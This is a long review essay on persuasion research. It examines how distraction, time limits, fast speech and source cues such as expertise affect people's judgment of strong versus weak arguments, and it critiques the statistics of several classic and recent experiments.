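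Distracted students' attitudes still correlated with their beliefs about the outcomes, at .47, against .62 for undistracted students. This seems to count against the theory that distracted students did not use those beliefs to form their attitudes. Albarracin and Wyer reply that these students formed an attitude from their mood, then adjusted their beliefs to suit it. A statistical model in which attitudes influenced beliefs fitted the distracted group's answers better than one in which beliefs influenced attitudes. The model is weak evidence of causation, because the group had only about 40 people and all the ratings were taken in one sitting.

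Rating each claim before giving a verdict might help distracted readers. Half the questionnaires roughly tested this by placing questions about outcomes before questions about attitudes, and the order made no reliable difference. But the test was a poor one, because few students saw each version and all of them had already stated how they intended to vote.

The students also rated the strong arguments as more convincing than the weak ones (6.32 against 3.79 out of 10) and more valid (6.46 against 4.69). These ratings are closer to what a paid rater has to produce than the attitude scores are. But Albarracin and Wyer report them only for distracted and undistracted students combined, so it is unknown whether students who failed to use the arguments in forming an attitude could still tell which were better.

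### Ten minutes instead of five

If distraction only delays the combining step, people with more time should be able to finish it. Albarracin and Wyer tested this in a third experiment, which repeated the first with 164 new students and gave them ten minutes to read the newsletter instead of five. The argument-quality gaps in attitudes were:

| | Undistracted | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes (first experiment) | 2.61 | 0.62 |
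| Ten minutes (third experiment) | 1.05 | 1.10 |

When readers had ten minutes, distraction no longer affected the gap, and Albarracin and Wyer concluded that the extra time had let distracted readers base their attitudes on the arguments.

But most of the change came from the undistracted readers. Their gap was 1.56 points smaller than in the first experiment, while the gap for distracted readers was only 0.48 points larger. Each change has a margin of error of about a point and a half, based on the published test statistics. The increase among distracted readers, which would count as the repair, could therefore easily be due to chance.

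The other measures didn't show much recovery either. In a straw poll at the end of each experiment, students voted on whether to introduce the exams. In the first experiment, strong arguments raised the share voting yes by 51 percentage points without distraction and 38 with it. In the third experiment the figures were 46 and 26, so distraction reduced the effect of strong arguments slightly more when students had longer to read. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but the votes don't support the idea that more time removed the problem.

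Albarracin and Wyer did not assign students at random to five minutes or ten, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The third experiment was not part of the doctoral research that produced the first two, and 73% of its participants were women, compared with 54% in the first. To show that more time repairs scrutiny, an experimenter would have to vary both time and distraction in one experiment, then check that extra time widened the gap between distracted readers' responses to strong and weak arguments.

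Albarracin and Wyer suggest that the gap shrank among undistracted students because ten minutes gave them time to think of points the newsletter had left out. They had earlier asked 67 other students to list their thoughts about the exams, and the seven most common were all drawbacks. Such thoughts would count against the exams whichever newsletter a student had read, and so weaken the effect of its arguments. In line with this, undistracted students' own knowledge of the subject predicted their attitudes better in the third experiment than in the first, and the newsletter's claims predicted them less well.

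If this explanation is right, more thinking can narrow the argument-quality gap. The two gaps of about 1.1 points in the third experiment could then have different causes, with undistracted readers considering more than the newsletter's arguments and distracted readers only partly weighing them. Another possibility is that students' minds wandered because ten minutes was far too long for one reading of 657 words.

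Extra time did not stop mood from influencing distracted readers. Those in a good mood were still 1.16 points more favourable than those in a bad one, while undistracted readers showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Albarracin and Wyer write in their abstract that more time weakened the influence of mood, but they conclude in their results that it did not. More time may therefore let distracted people respond to the arguments again while an irrelevant feeling still influences them.

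### Believing a claim by default

According to a different theory, evaluation fails much earlier, when people check each claim. Descartes held that people can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare Spinoza's view to a library that tags its fiction and leaves its nonfiction untagged, so that a novel the librarian has not yet read looks like nonfiction.

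Gilbert and his co-authors saw that interrupting people could help decide between the two views. If Spinoza was right, interruptions should make people mistake false claims for true ones, but not true claims for false ones. Descartes's view gives no reason to expect errors in only one direction.

In the first of three studies, 35 women tried to learn what they believed was Hopi vocabulary from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most of the sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and participants had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, participants were tested on whether each sentence had been true or false. The interruption made little difference to accuracy on sentences marked true, which was 55% without the tone and 58% with it, but it reduced accuracy on sentences marked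 false from 55% to 35%.

Gilbert and colleagues found no sign that participants guessed "true" whenever they could not remember. When the test included sentences that participants had never seen, they called 8% of them false and 3% true. When participants wrongly called a false sentence true, they took no longer to answer if a tone had interrupted them.

The experiment was small, though, with each woman seeing only two interrupted sentences marked false. Of the 20-point fall in accuracy, 12 points came from participants calling false sentences true. The other 8 came from participants saying a sentence had come without a verdict or had not appeared at all, which doesn't show that they believed it.

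A second study used silent videos of smiling men instead of sentences, and 18 women were told whether each man's happiness was real or fake. Interruption reduced their accuracy on the fake smiles from 65% to 35% and had no such effect on the real ones. It reduced accuracy just as much when the women learned that a smile was fake before seeing it, which suggests that a warning does not let people withhold belief.

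The third study had no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged whether statements about it were true. If they had speed-read a false statement a few seconds before judging it, their accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. If they had judged the same statement before, their accuracy improved. So the harm came from reading the statement without evaluating it, not from merely having seen it. This result bears most clearly on hurried reading, though the effect was modest.

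Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone studied more consequential decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious. Half the participants had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while reading the false statements. Everyone then recommended prison terms, with a maximum of 20 years.

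According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), participants with no second task recommended sentences of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they made it sound milder, which was not a reliable difference. Participants who had to watch for digits recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the crime was made to sound worse as when it was made to sound milder. The essay also describes an experiment in which people under time pressure read false information about a college student, and it affected how much they said they liked the student.

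### What the critics found

Uri Hasson and colleagues objected in 2005 that people learn almost nothing from finding out that a twyrin is not a doctor, so they have little reason to remember it. But finding out that it is false that someone is rich tells you something about that person. Hasson's team found that people could withhold belief when a claim's falsity was informative in this way. The one-sided errors in the vocabulary study may therefore be partly due to its odd sentences.

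Other critics attribute the bias towards believing to the limited answers people are allowed to give. In 2015 Street and Richardson found that people who had to answer "true" or "false" immediately tended to say "true", as Gilbert's theory predicts, but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, then tested this explanation with interruptions. Students watched silent clips of people describing someone they had supposedly met on holiday, while the screen told them whether each speaker was lying and a tone interrupted some trials. Students who later had to choose between "truth" and "lie" leaned towards "truth" for the interrupted speakers, but those who could also answer "unsure" did not.

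Street and Kingstone conclude that interruption leaves people uncertain, and that if forced to guess, they go by what usually happens. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, the usual guess is "true". Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess "false".

This is a reasonable explanation of the forced-choice results, but it fits the vocabulary study less well. Participants in that study could answer that they had received no information about whether a sentence was true, and they still made one-sided errors. A defender of Spinoza might add that Street and Kingstone discarded the "unsure" answers before measuring the bias, which may have removed some people who would have leaned towards "true". However, the "no information" button did not mean quite the same as "unsure", because someone who remembered seeing a verdict but had forgotten what it was had no accurate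 button to press.

*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) presents the strongest challenge to the crime-report result. In one experiment, 74 students in Brussels listened to similar reports in which one speaker read the true statements and another the false ones. Half the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements affected judgments of the criminals by about the same amount whether students were counting (0.48 standard deviations) or not (0.57). A closer copy of the 1993 procedure, with coloured text and a digit task, produced the same pattern among 43 students.

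These experiments were large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one, but not necessarily a much smaller one. In the version with digits, participants responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so some may have partly ignored the task. But the second task impaired their memory of the statements, so it placed some load on them.

Pantazi and colleagues suspect that people understand a false statement correctly but later forget that it was labelled false. The form of the text also seems to matter, because the bias towards remembering false statements as true largely disappeared when they presented statements one at a time with a "true" or "false" label, rather than as part of a story.

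Evidence on fact-checks also counts against automatic belief. If understanding a claim means accepting it, someone who reads a correction while distracted should believe the false claim more than someone who has never seen it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found no such effect in an experiment with about 400 people. The correction reduced belief in the false claim among readers with full attention, while distracted readers believed it about as much as people who had seen nothing.

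The dispute continues, partly because each side can explain much of the other's data. In *Thinking is Believing*, the philosopher Mandelbaum defends the strong view that people cannot consider a claim without believing it. Psychologists still apply the theory, and *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* uses it to explain why people under load or time pressure might accept false health information online. The experiments support a weaker claim, that interrupted people sometimes mistake false statements for true ones more often than they mistake true ones for false. They do not establish that belief is automatic, and Pantazi and colleagues' results suggest that full attention gives less protection than the 1993 experiments implied.

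Gilbert and his co-authors thought their theory could also explain why distracted people are easier to persuade, since such people accept what they hear and never go on to reject it. That fits the increase in agreement with the weak message in the tuition experiment, but not the fall in agreement with the strong message, because accepting good arguments automatically should not make anyone less favourable. Albarracin and Wyer's results also fit the theory poorly. Distraction should have made weak arguments more believable, but the weak newsletters raised belief in their outcomes by 0.30 points among distracted readers and 0.60 among the rest.

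### What an interrupted evaluator would get wrong

Suppose someone is reading a report that recommends a water filter. The report correctly says that the filter removes lead and costs less than bottled water, but falsely adds that the health ministry has approved it. A phone call interrupts the reader near the end.

If Albarracin and Wyer are right, the reader could still judge each claim sensibly, and notice that the ministry's approval sounds doubtful. The mistake would be in the overall verdict, which might depend more on the reader's mood than on those judgments, and could be too harsh as easily as too generous. A few quiet minutes might be enough to correct it, since the reader has already judged each claim.

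Gilbert's theory predicts that the reader will believe the ministry has approved the filter, and so will think too well of the report, but will not start to doubt the true claims about lead and cost. Extra time would help only if the reader used it to go back and check the claim about the ministry, and even then some conclusions already drawn from that claim might go uncorrected. *Thinking Backward* (Gilbert and Osborne, 1989) reports that people who had been busy while forming an impression of someone could sometimes correct it afterwards, but did not correct further inferences they had already drawn from it.

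On Street and Kingstone's account, the reader would be unsure about the ministry's approval and, if forced to judge the claim true or false, would rely on how accurate such reports usually are. Someone used to reliable reports would accept the claim, and someone used to advertising would reject it. An "unsure" option would let the reader report the doubt instead of having to choose.

Pantazi and colleagues' findings suggest that silencing the phone might not be enough. Even if a note in the margin had marked the claim about the ministry as false, an undisturbed reader might later remember the approval but forget the note, and think better of the filter as a result.

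## What time limits do to the judgment of arguments

A time limit reduces the time a reader has to evaluate an argument, whereas a distraction such as a phone call takes away attention. The effect of a time limit depends on what the reader would have done with the lost time. Psychologists use the term "time pressure" for at least four things: showing people a message briefly, playing it faster, setting a deadline for their answer, and telling them to hurry. Each affects a different part of evaluation, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

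| What the experimenter does | Step most likely to suffer | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the message briefly | Taking in the claims and reasons | People may read only the opening |
| Plays the message faster | Judging each reason before the next one arrives | The speaker may seem more confident |
| Sets a deadline for the answer | Recalling evidence against the claim and reaching a verdict | People may fall back on what they already believe |
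| Tells people to hurry | Whichever step people decide to cut short | People may care less about getting the answer right |

A deadline limits time for reading as well as thinking if it is measured from when the message appears. Someone who saw a message for only a few seconds may have all afternoon to think about it, but can think only about the parts they took in. An instruction to hurry may not reduce the time available, since people can often ignore it and take as long as they like.

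### A brief look at the message

Having little time to read an argument should mainly harm comprehension. Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, tested whether poor comprehension makes people rely on the source. Participants read a description of a new product whose inventor was either an expert or a novice. The researchers varied reading time in one study and background knowledge in the other. In both studies, the inventor's expertise affected attitudes only among people who understood little of the description.

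Lack of background knowledge had the same effect as lack of time, so the short exposure probably worked by reducing comprehension rather than by making people feel rushed. But poor comprehension does not always help an expert persuade. In a pilot study, people who could not follow the description blamed its source and thought less of the message.

Ratneshwar and Chaiken compared inventors rather than strong and weak descriptions, so their results do not show whether people with little time could still tell strong arguments from weak ones. Sparks and Areni (2008) did vary argument strength in *Style Versus Substance*, giving 118 business students a transcript of about 600 words in which a man recommended a computer scanner. In the strong version, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds to scan a document, cost less than $200 and had a five-year warranty. In the weak version, it took 5 to 10 minutes,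 cost $300 and had a 30-day warranty. Half the transcripts were full of hesitations such as "um" and "I guess".

Some students had five minutes to read the transcript, while others had 20 seconds and knew beforehand that they would have to be quick. Finishing in 20 seconds would have meant reading 1,800 words a minute, several times faster than most adults can read, so these students could only skim. The table shows how favourably students then rated buying the scanner on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged over the confident and hesitant versions.

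| | Five minutes | Twenty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong message | 5.05 | 4.59 |
| Weak message | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Gap | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| Average of the two | 4.21 | 4.06 |

Students who had 20 seconds correctly answered an average of 1.1 out of five multiple-choice questions about the arguments, compared with 3.4 for students who had five minutes. Guessing would produce an average of 1.25 if each question had four options. The 20-second group still preferred the strong scanner to the weak one by about a point. This preference was 0.63 points smaller than in the five-minute group, but the difference could be due to chance, because the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.8.

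These students could probably tell the scanners apart because the differences were so obvious. Those with 20 seconds did best on questions about the first two arguments, which suggests that they read the opening and little else. Someone who reads that a scan takes up to ten minutes has little need to read further. Each version's eight arguments were also either all strong or all weak, so a student who had read two could safely guess the quality of the rest.

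The short exposure had a clearer effect on the thoughts that students listed. Students with five minutes listed an average of about 2.5 thoughts about the arguments, and those with 20 seconds listed 1.1. Sparks and Areni also subtracted each student's unfavourable thoughts about the arguments from the favourable ones. The difference between the strong and weak messages on this measure fell from 2.8 to 1.0, a drop too large to put down to chance. The short exposure prevented much of the thinking that normally follows a message, but the students needed little of it to choose between these two scanners.

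Sparks and Areni also asked students how valid, persuasive and convincing the testimonial was, which is closer to judging an argument than to agreeing with it. Students rated the strong content 4.06 and the weak content 3.01 on a seven-point scale, and the difference did not reliably depend on reading time. Sparks and Areni concluded that the students with 20 seconds had recognized the weak arguments as weak. They probably had, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate decline in how well students recognized them.

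### Faster speech

Listeners have to take arguments in the order and at the speed they arrive, whereas a reader who is short of time can skip ahead to a product's price. Faster speech therefore mostly removes the time a listener would use to think about one argument before hearing the next.

*Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion* (Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran, 1986) reports a series of experiments with time-compressed advertisements. People paid less attention to the faster advertisements and had fewer thoughts about their claims. Their attitudes to the brand depended less on the quality of the message and more on the credibility of the source. *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments* (Hausknecht and Moore, 1986) repeated the work after correcting possible flaws in the design. Time compression again interfered with people's thinking about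 the message, but this time it did not make them pay more attention to anything else.

Faster speech can also persuade without limiting thought, because listeners often assume a fast talker is confident and knowledgeable. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, separated this effect from the loss of scrutiny. They played strong or weak messages at 180 or 220 words a minute to people for whom the topic was either moderately or highly relevant. The faster speech reduced the difference in agreement between strong and weak arguments in both groups. It raised overall agreement only when the topic was moderately relevant, and it did so by making the speaker seem more credible.

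In *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) point out that most of these experiments compared only two speeds, and that older ways of speeding up a recording could change how the voice sounded. They digitally altered recordings of one woman to change only her speed, using seven speeds from 113 to 218 words a minute. Across six experiments, 3,958 people heard strong or weak arguments for giving students lower tuition fees in return for part-time work at their university.

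In the first experiment, which had 332 Canadian students, argument strength accounted for about 3% of the variation in attitudes at 113 words a minute, 15% at 148, 10% at 192 and 6% at 197. Very slow speech, like very fast speech, thus seemed to make listeners worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, perhaps because it bored or tired them. The second experiment, at a Spanish university, only partly replicated this pattern. The difference in attitudes between listeners who heard strong arguments and those who heard weak ones was about the same at 113 words a minute as at the speaker's normal 174, but smaller at 202.

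When Guyer and colleagues pooled all six experiments, the gap was again largest at moderate speeds. Listeners' ratings of how well they could follow the message statistically accounted for this pattern. The speaker sounded more confident as she sped up, at least to a point, but this did not explain why the gap changed. These results support the view that fast speech makes listeners worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones by reducing their capacity to scrutinize them. However, listeners gave the ratings after hearing the message, and people who have thought about a message may feel that they followed it better.

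The pooled result was only just significant (*p* = .031), and not every experiment showed the pattern on its own. Guyer and colleagues had also originally predicted a linear effect for the second experiment. The effect was probably small. Rough calculations from the published coefficients suggest that the gap averaged about one point across all speeds, and was about 0.3 points smaller at 218 words a minute than at the speaker's normal speed. Smith and Shaffer's fast recording was played at a similar speed to the 218-word version. Fast but understandable speech therefore seems to make people somewhat worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, but far from unable to do so.

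### A deadline for the answer

Reasoning problems are useful for studying the effects of time limits because logic determines which answers are correct. Consider the argument that all dogs have four legs, all poodles have four legs, and therefore all poodles are dogs. The conclusion is true, but the premises do not support it, since the same reasoning would show that cats are dogs. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion, and to reject valid ones when they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias. Participants have to judge whether a conclusion follows, not whether they agree with it, so these problems test the judgment of arguments more directly than most persuasion experiments do.

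When people have only 10 seconds to answer, belief bias increases substantially and they give fewer logically correct answers than under the standard procedure. A common explanation is that people quickly form an answer from what they already believe and sometimes correct it through slower analysis. A deadline interrupts that analysis, so more of the quick answers go uncorrected.

Later findings suggest this explanation is too simple. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 experiment by Evans, Handley and Bacon in which giving people less time to view problems did not increase belief bias. Thompson and colleagues (2018) argue that judgments based on logical validity can also be quick, and that which kind of judgment is faster depends on the task and the instructions. If so, a deadline should impair judgment only when the logic takes longer to work out than the deadline allows.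 Ten seconds may be enough for the argument about poodles but not for one whose flaw takes several steps to find.

In 2020, Bago, Rand and Pennycook asked 1,635 people whether news headlines were true. One group answered each headline quickly while holding unrelated information in memory, then answered again with no time limit or memory task. They believed fewer false headlines the second time, but their belief in true headlines changed little. A separate group, who answered only once and without restrictions, also believed fewer false headlines than the first group did in its quick answers, so the improvement did not come merely from being asked twice. The extra thought did not increase political bias, contrary to what some theories of motivated reasoning would predict.

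The one-sided errors resemble what Gilbert and his colleagues found when they interrupted people learning Hopi words. But Bago, Rand and Pennycook combined a deadline with a memory task, so their results do not show how much the deadline alone impaired judgment. Headlines also make claims without giving reasons, so people who rejected a false one on reflection had probably compared it with what they already knew, which is only one part of scrutinizing an argument.

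### An instruction to hurry

Telling people to hurry may change how much they want to think as well as how much they can. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, proposed that people under time pressure "freeze" on an early judgment and become less aware of alternatives or contrary evidence. In three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers, they looked for freezing in first impressions, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring, which is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen just before.

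Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would increase freezing and that fear of being wrong would reduce it. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985) reports three more experiments on first impressions, which strongly confirmed both predictions and agreed with the earlier findings. These later experiments seem to have used something other than time pressure to make people want a quick, definite answer, so they support Kruglanski and Freund's explanation more than they support any claim about time limits themselves.

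The effect of fear helps to separate motivation from capacity. If hurried people relied on early information only because they had no time to consider the rest, fear of making a mistake should not have helped them much. It did help, which suggests that they could have considered more but had chosen not to. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) later described the motive as a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on an issue. People with a strong need for closure want an answer as soon as possible and then want to keep it.

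The argument-quality gap is a poor way to detect this kind of error. Suppose a job application opens with two glowing references, and later pages reveal that the applicant invented a degree. A hurried reader who decided after the references would badly misjudge the applicant. But an experimenter who used one message with only strong arguments and another with only weak ones would miss this error, because a judgment made after the first argument would still be right at the end. Instructions to hurry could therefore make people much worse at evaluating mixed material without narrowing the gap.

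### When extra time does not help

If time limits leave people with unfinished thoughts, a pause after the message should allow them to finish. Handley and Runnion (2011), in *Evidence That Unconscious Thinking Influences Persuasion Based on Argument Quality*, played 144 students the familiar case for comprehensive exams. The message was about 600 words long and was read at 220 words a minute, so it lasted less than three minutes. Some students reported their attitudes immediately. Others first had three minutes to think carefully about the exams. A third group spent those three minutes watching a sequence of numbers and pressing a key whenever a number matched the one two places earlier, which makes it very hard to think about anything else. Attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 9, were as follows.

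| After the message | Strong | Weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 6.16 | 5.74 | 0.42 |
| Thought for three minutes | 6.00 | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Did the number task for three minutes | 6.62 | 5.44 | 1.18 |

Only the students who did the number task responded reliably to the strength of the arguments. Handley and Runnion concluded that these students had kept evaluating the message unconsciously. They drew on work by Ap Dijksterhuis, who reported in 2004 that people choosing among four apartments sometimes made better choices after three minutes of distraction than after three minutes of thought.

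The experiment is too small to support such a surprising conclusion. Handley and Runnion did not find a significant interaction between argument strength and what students did after the message, so the three gaps may differ only by chance. Students' impressions of the author showed a significant interaction in the same direction. This offers some support, but it was one of several measures. The main attitude score is also hard to interpret because it combined questions about whether the exams were a good idea with questions about whether the arguments were strong or convincing.

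In 2009, Lassiter and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation for results of this kind. They argued that people form an impression as the information arrives, and that distracted people report this impression afterwards. People told to think may instead discard it and build a worse one from the few details they remember. Handley and Runnion reply that students who answered immediately should then have done as well as those who did the number task. But the two groups' gaps differed by 0.76 points, with a margin of error of about one point, so it is not clear that the immediate group did any worse.

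The wider theory has not held up well. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 participants and found no advantage for unconscious thought, and their meta-analysis suggested that earlier positive results came mostly from small studies. Handley and Runnion's data are therefore better evidence for the more modest claim that three minutes of deliberate thought did not noticeably help students who had heard the arguments too fast, perhaps because they could no longer go back to arguments they had missed.

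Longer exposure can also increase agreement without improving judgment. *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time* found that an expert's message can become more persuasive to people under cognitive load just because it lasts longer. The preprint argues that persuasion without much thought becomes likely over a long period unless people actively resist it. The experiments did not compare strong and weak arguments, but they suggest that time spent with a message is not a reliable measure of scrutiny.

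People may agree most with an argument when they have a moderate amount of time to judge it. Kao (2011), in *Message sidedness in advertising*, showed 336 undergraduates an advertisement under low, moderate or high time pressure. The advertisement either gave only the product's good points (one-sided) or also admitted some drawbacks (two-sided). Students liked the advertisements most under moderate pressure. Those who enjoy demanding thought found the two-sided version more persuasive under low or moderate pressure, but the difference disappeared under high pressure.

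This looks like a loss of discrimination, but the other students' results were much stranger. Students who do not enjoy demanding thought preferred the one-sided advertisement under low pressure, the two-sided one under moderate pressure, and the one-sided one again under high pressure. Neither of the main theories of persuasion obviously predicts this pattern. The groups were also small, with only about 28 people in each after the 336 participants were split by personality, advertisement and time pressure. And a two-sided advertisement is not necessarily better argued than a one-sided one. Kao's experiment is therefore better evidence that time pressure changes people's responses than that it makes their judgments worse.

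### How severe a limit has to be

The share of time that a limit removes poorly predicts how much it impairs the judgment of arguments. Sparks and Areni removed 93% of their students' reading time, yet the difference in attitudes between strong and weak arguments shrank by little more than a third. Smith and Shaffer's faster recording removed only 18% of the listening time, and according to Handley and Runnion's account, strong arguments then had no advantage over weak ones. Chance may explain part of the contrast, since Guyer and colleagues found a much smaller effect at a similar speed, but the readers, unlike the listeners, could also look for what mattered.

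Comparing the time people have with the time they need is more useful. Anand and Sternthal (1990), in *Ease of message processing as a moderator of repetition effects in advertising*, did this by repeating advertisements, which gives people more time with the same content. Repetition made a difficult advertisement more effective. A moderately difficult one became more effective and then less so, while an easy one became less effective and then more so. The study measured how much people liked a brand, not how well they judged an argument, but its results suggest why extra time can help with one message and not another, and why Albarracin and Wyer's undistracted readers responded no more to argument strength with ten minutes than with five.

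The time people need to judge an argument depends mainly on its flaw. They can see in a few seconds that a scanner is slow and expensive, so even a severe time limit may do little harm to that judgment. A limit can also do little harm when almost nobody notices the flaw anyway, as with the Nijmegen students, and a few more minutes might not help either.

Time limits should do the most harm between these extremes, where people can find a flaw but only with some work. The syllogisms are the clearest example, because people who could have answered correctly with more time failed to do so in 10 seconds. The speeded messages provide similar but weaker evidence about agreement. The same time limit will therefore be harmless for some arguments and damaging for others, and people in a hurry may be unable to tell which kind they are reading.

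## Whether judgment shifts to cues when capacity falls

Someone too distracted to judge an argument might rely on the source's reputation, but they might also guess, stay undecided or keep an earlier opinion. So even if arguments lose influence when capacity falls, cues such as reputation do not necessarily gain influence. Writers on persuasion often treat these two claims as one.

To find out whether cues gain influence, an experimenter has to vary a cue, for example by telling half the participants that a message came from an expert and the other half that it came from a novice. The cue's effect is the average agreement with the expert minus the average agreement with the novice. If the experimenter also varies argument quality, the same experiment can show whether arguments lose influence. The invented figures below show two possible results.

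| | Full attention | Distracted, if only arguments lose influence | Distracted, if the cue also gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert minus novice | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If only the arguments lose influence, the source's share of the combined effect rises from a fifth to a half, even though the source sways people no more than before. The elaboration likelihood model predicts a change in relative influence, so its defenders could count the result as a success whether or not the source's own effect had grown. The difference matters in practice because false credentials would do more harm to distracted people than to attentive ones only if that effect had grown.

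Petty, Wells and Brock varied only the arguments in their tuition experiments. *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, 2004) still cites that work as evidence that distraction makes people more likely to respond to a source's expertise. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) calls this kind of conclusion an "inferred interaction", because researchers have seen distraction change the effect of arguments and assumed that it does not change the effect of cues in the same way.

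### Credible sources and familiar phrases

Kiesler and Mathog (1968) found that distraction increased agreement with credible sources but not with less credible ones, so credibility mattered more to distracted listeners. This supports the claim that cues gain influence. But they did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, so their result does not show that listeners relied on the source because they could no longer judge the arguments.

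In 1997 Howard compared familiar phrases with literal ones of similar length and meaning, for example "don't put all your eggs in one basket" with "don't risk everything on a single venture". The familiar wording was more persuasive to people who were distracted, had little stake in the issue, or didn't much enjoy demanding thought. In the abstract, which the blog post *Are clichés persuasive?* reproduces, Howard treats familiar phrases as cues because people grasp them easily.

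However, both phrases give the same reason for spreading one's risks. Distracted people may still respond to arguments but prefer the proverb because it is the version they can take in.

People with little capacity to scrutinize arguments would have good reason to use cues if cues make judgment easier. Meinert and Krämer (2022), in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, tested whether they do by asking 185 people to choose between two alternatives. People decided faster when they had a sign of a source's expertise, but their choices still depended on the other information, which someone following a simple rule of thumb would have ignored. Nobody had a second task, so the experiment does not show that people rely on expertise more when distracted.

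Hilbig and colleagues (2012) limited the time people had to answer questions such as which of two cities is larger. A simple rule for such questions is to choose the city whose name you recognize. People with two seconds to answer used this rule more often than people with no limit, and relied less on anything else they knew. Time pressure shifted their judgment toward a cue, although the task didn't require them to evaluate an argument.

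### A hesitant speaker

Sparks and Areni varied the speaker's wording as a cue in their scanner experiment, along with the arguments and reading time. The 48 hesitations, hedges and tag questions in half the transcripts made the speaker sound unsure. The table shows how much more favourably students rated buying the scanner after strong arguments than weak ones, and after confident wording than hesitant wording.

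| | Five minutes | Twenty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| Confident minus hesitant wording | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Confident wording helped in both groups. Its effect was slightly smaller when students could only skim, probably by chance, and its weight relative to the arguments hardly changed. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase in the cue's effect, but a large one is unlikely. One reason for the lack of a clear increase may be that the hesitations ran all through the transcript, so students who skimmed missed many of them along with the arguments.

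Cues can also reduce scrutiny directly. Students given five minutes listed an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments when the speaker sounded confident, but only 1.4 when the speaker hesitated. Their thoughts also depended less on argument quality when the speaker hesitated. Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones did when the message was new to them, but not when earlier repetition had made it familiar. So a cue may lead people to neglect arguments even when nothing distracts them.

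Arguments can also change what people think of the source, as they did in the Missouri experiment. Reimer and colleagues found the same when they gave 97 psychology students in Basel an article about changing their own degree course. The students rated the author's expertise 0.70 points higher on a nine-point scale when told the author was an older psychology student rather than a younger chemistry student, and 1.64 points higher when the author's arguments were strong. The arguments seemed to affect attitudes partly by changing how expert the author appeared. If readers often judge expertise this way, distraction could weaken the source's influence too, since people who cannot follow the arguments have less to judge the author by.

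### Short cues and long arguments

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that people use cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener may reason that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and another that experts are usually right. Both apply a rule they already believe to a fact they have just learned. This theory, called the "unimodel", implies that distraction reduces the influence of any information that takes work to process, whether it concerns the issue or the source.

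In most persuasion experiments, the arguments take more work to process than the cue. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 influential studies by supporters of the two main theories and judged the cue easier to process in all of them. The cue was often a short statement about the source, while the message might be a 450-word description or a five-minute recording. The cue came before the arguments in nine studies and alongside them in the other four. Participants who seemed to rely on the source may therefore have relied on whatever was short or came first. In two of the studies, though, the cue and the arguments were about equally long, so length cannot explain all the results.

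To test their account, Kruglanski and Thompson lengthened the information about the source. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé for David Whittaker, which described his work on either university curricula or physical education for schoolchildren. They then read his letter in favour of comprehensive exams, which might soon affect their own university. Half the students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind throughout. A follow-up experiment repeated this procedure and added groups who read a two-sentence summary of about 50 words instead of the résumé.

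The table shows how much more students favoured the exams when Whittaker was an expert on curricula, on a scale from −4 to +4.

| Information about the source | No number to remember | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé (original experiment) | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| Résumé (follow-up) | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Two-sentence summary (follow-up) | 1.09 | 1.86 |

Students with nothing to remember favoured the exams more when the letter came from an expert. Having to remember a number eliminated this advantage among students who had to work out the writer's expertise from a page-long résumé, but not among those who read a summary. Distraction therefore does not automatically make people rely on the source's expertise, even though expertise is the standard example of a cue.

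The summary gave the expert a larger advantage under load, as expected if judgment shifts to cues, but the increase was not statistically reliable. With only about 16 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. It shows that a short cue can keep its influence under load, but not whether load increases that influence.

The negative figures are also hard for Kruglanski and Thompson to explain. Students under load favoured the exams more when Whittaker was not an expert, but his expertise should have made no difference if load merely stopped them from working out how expert he was. This difference could easily be chance in the original experiment, but it was of borderline statistical significance in the follow-up, and none of the theories predicts it.

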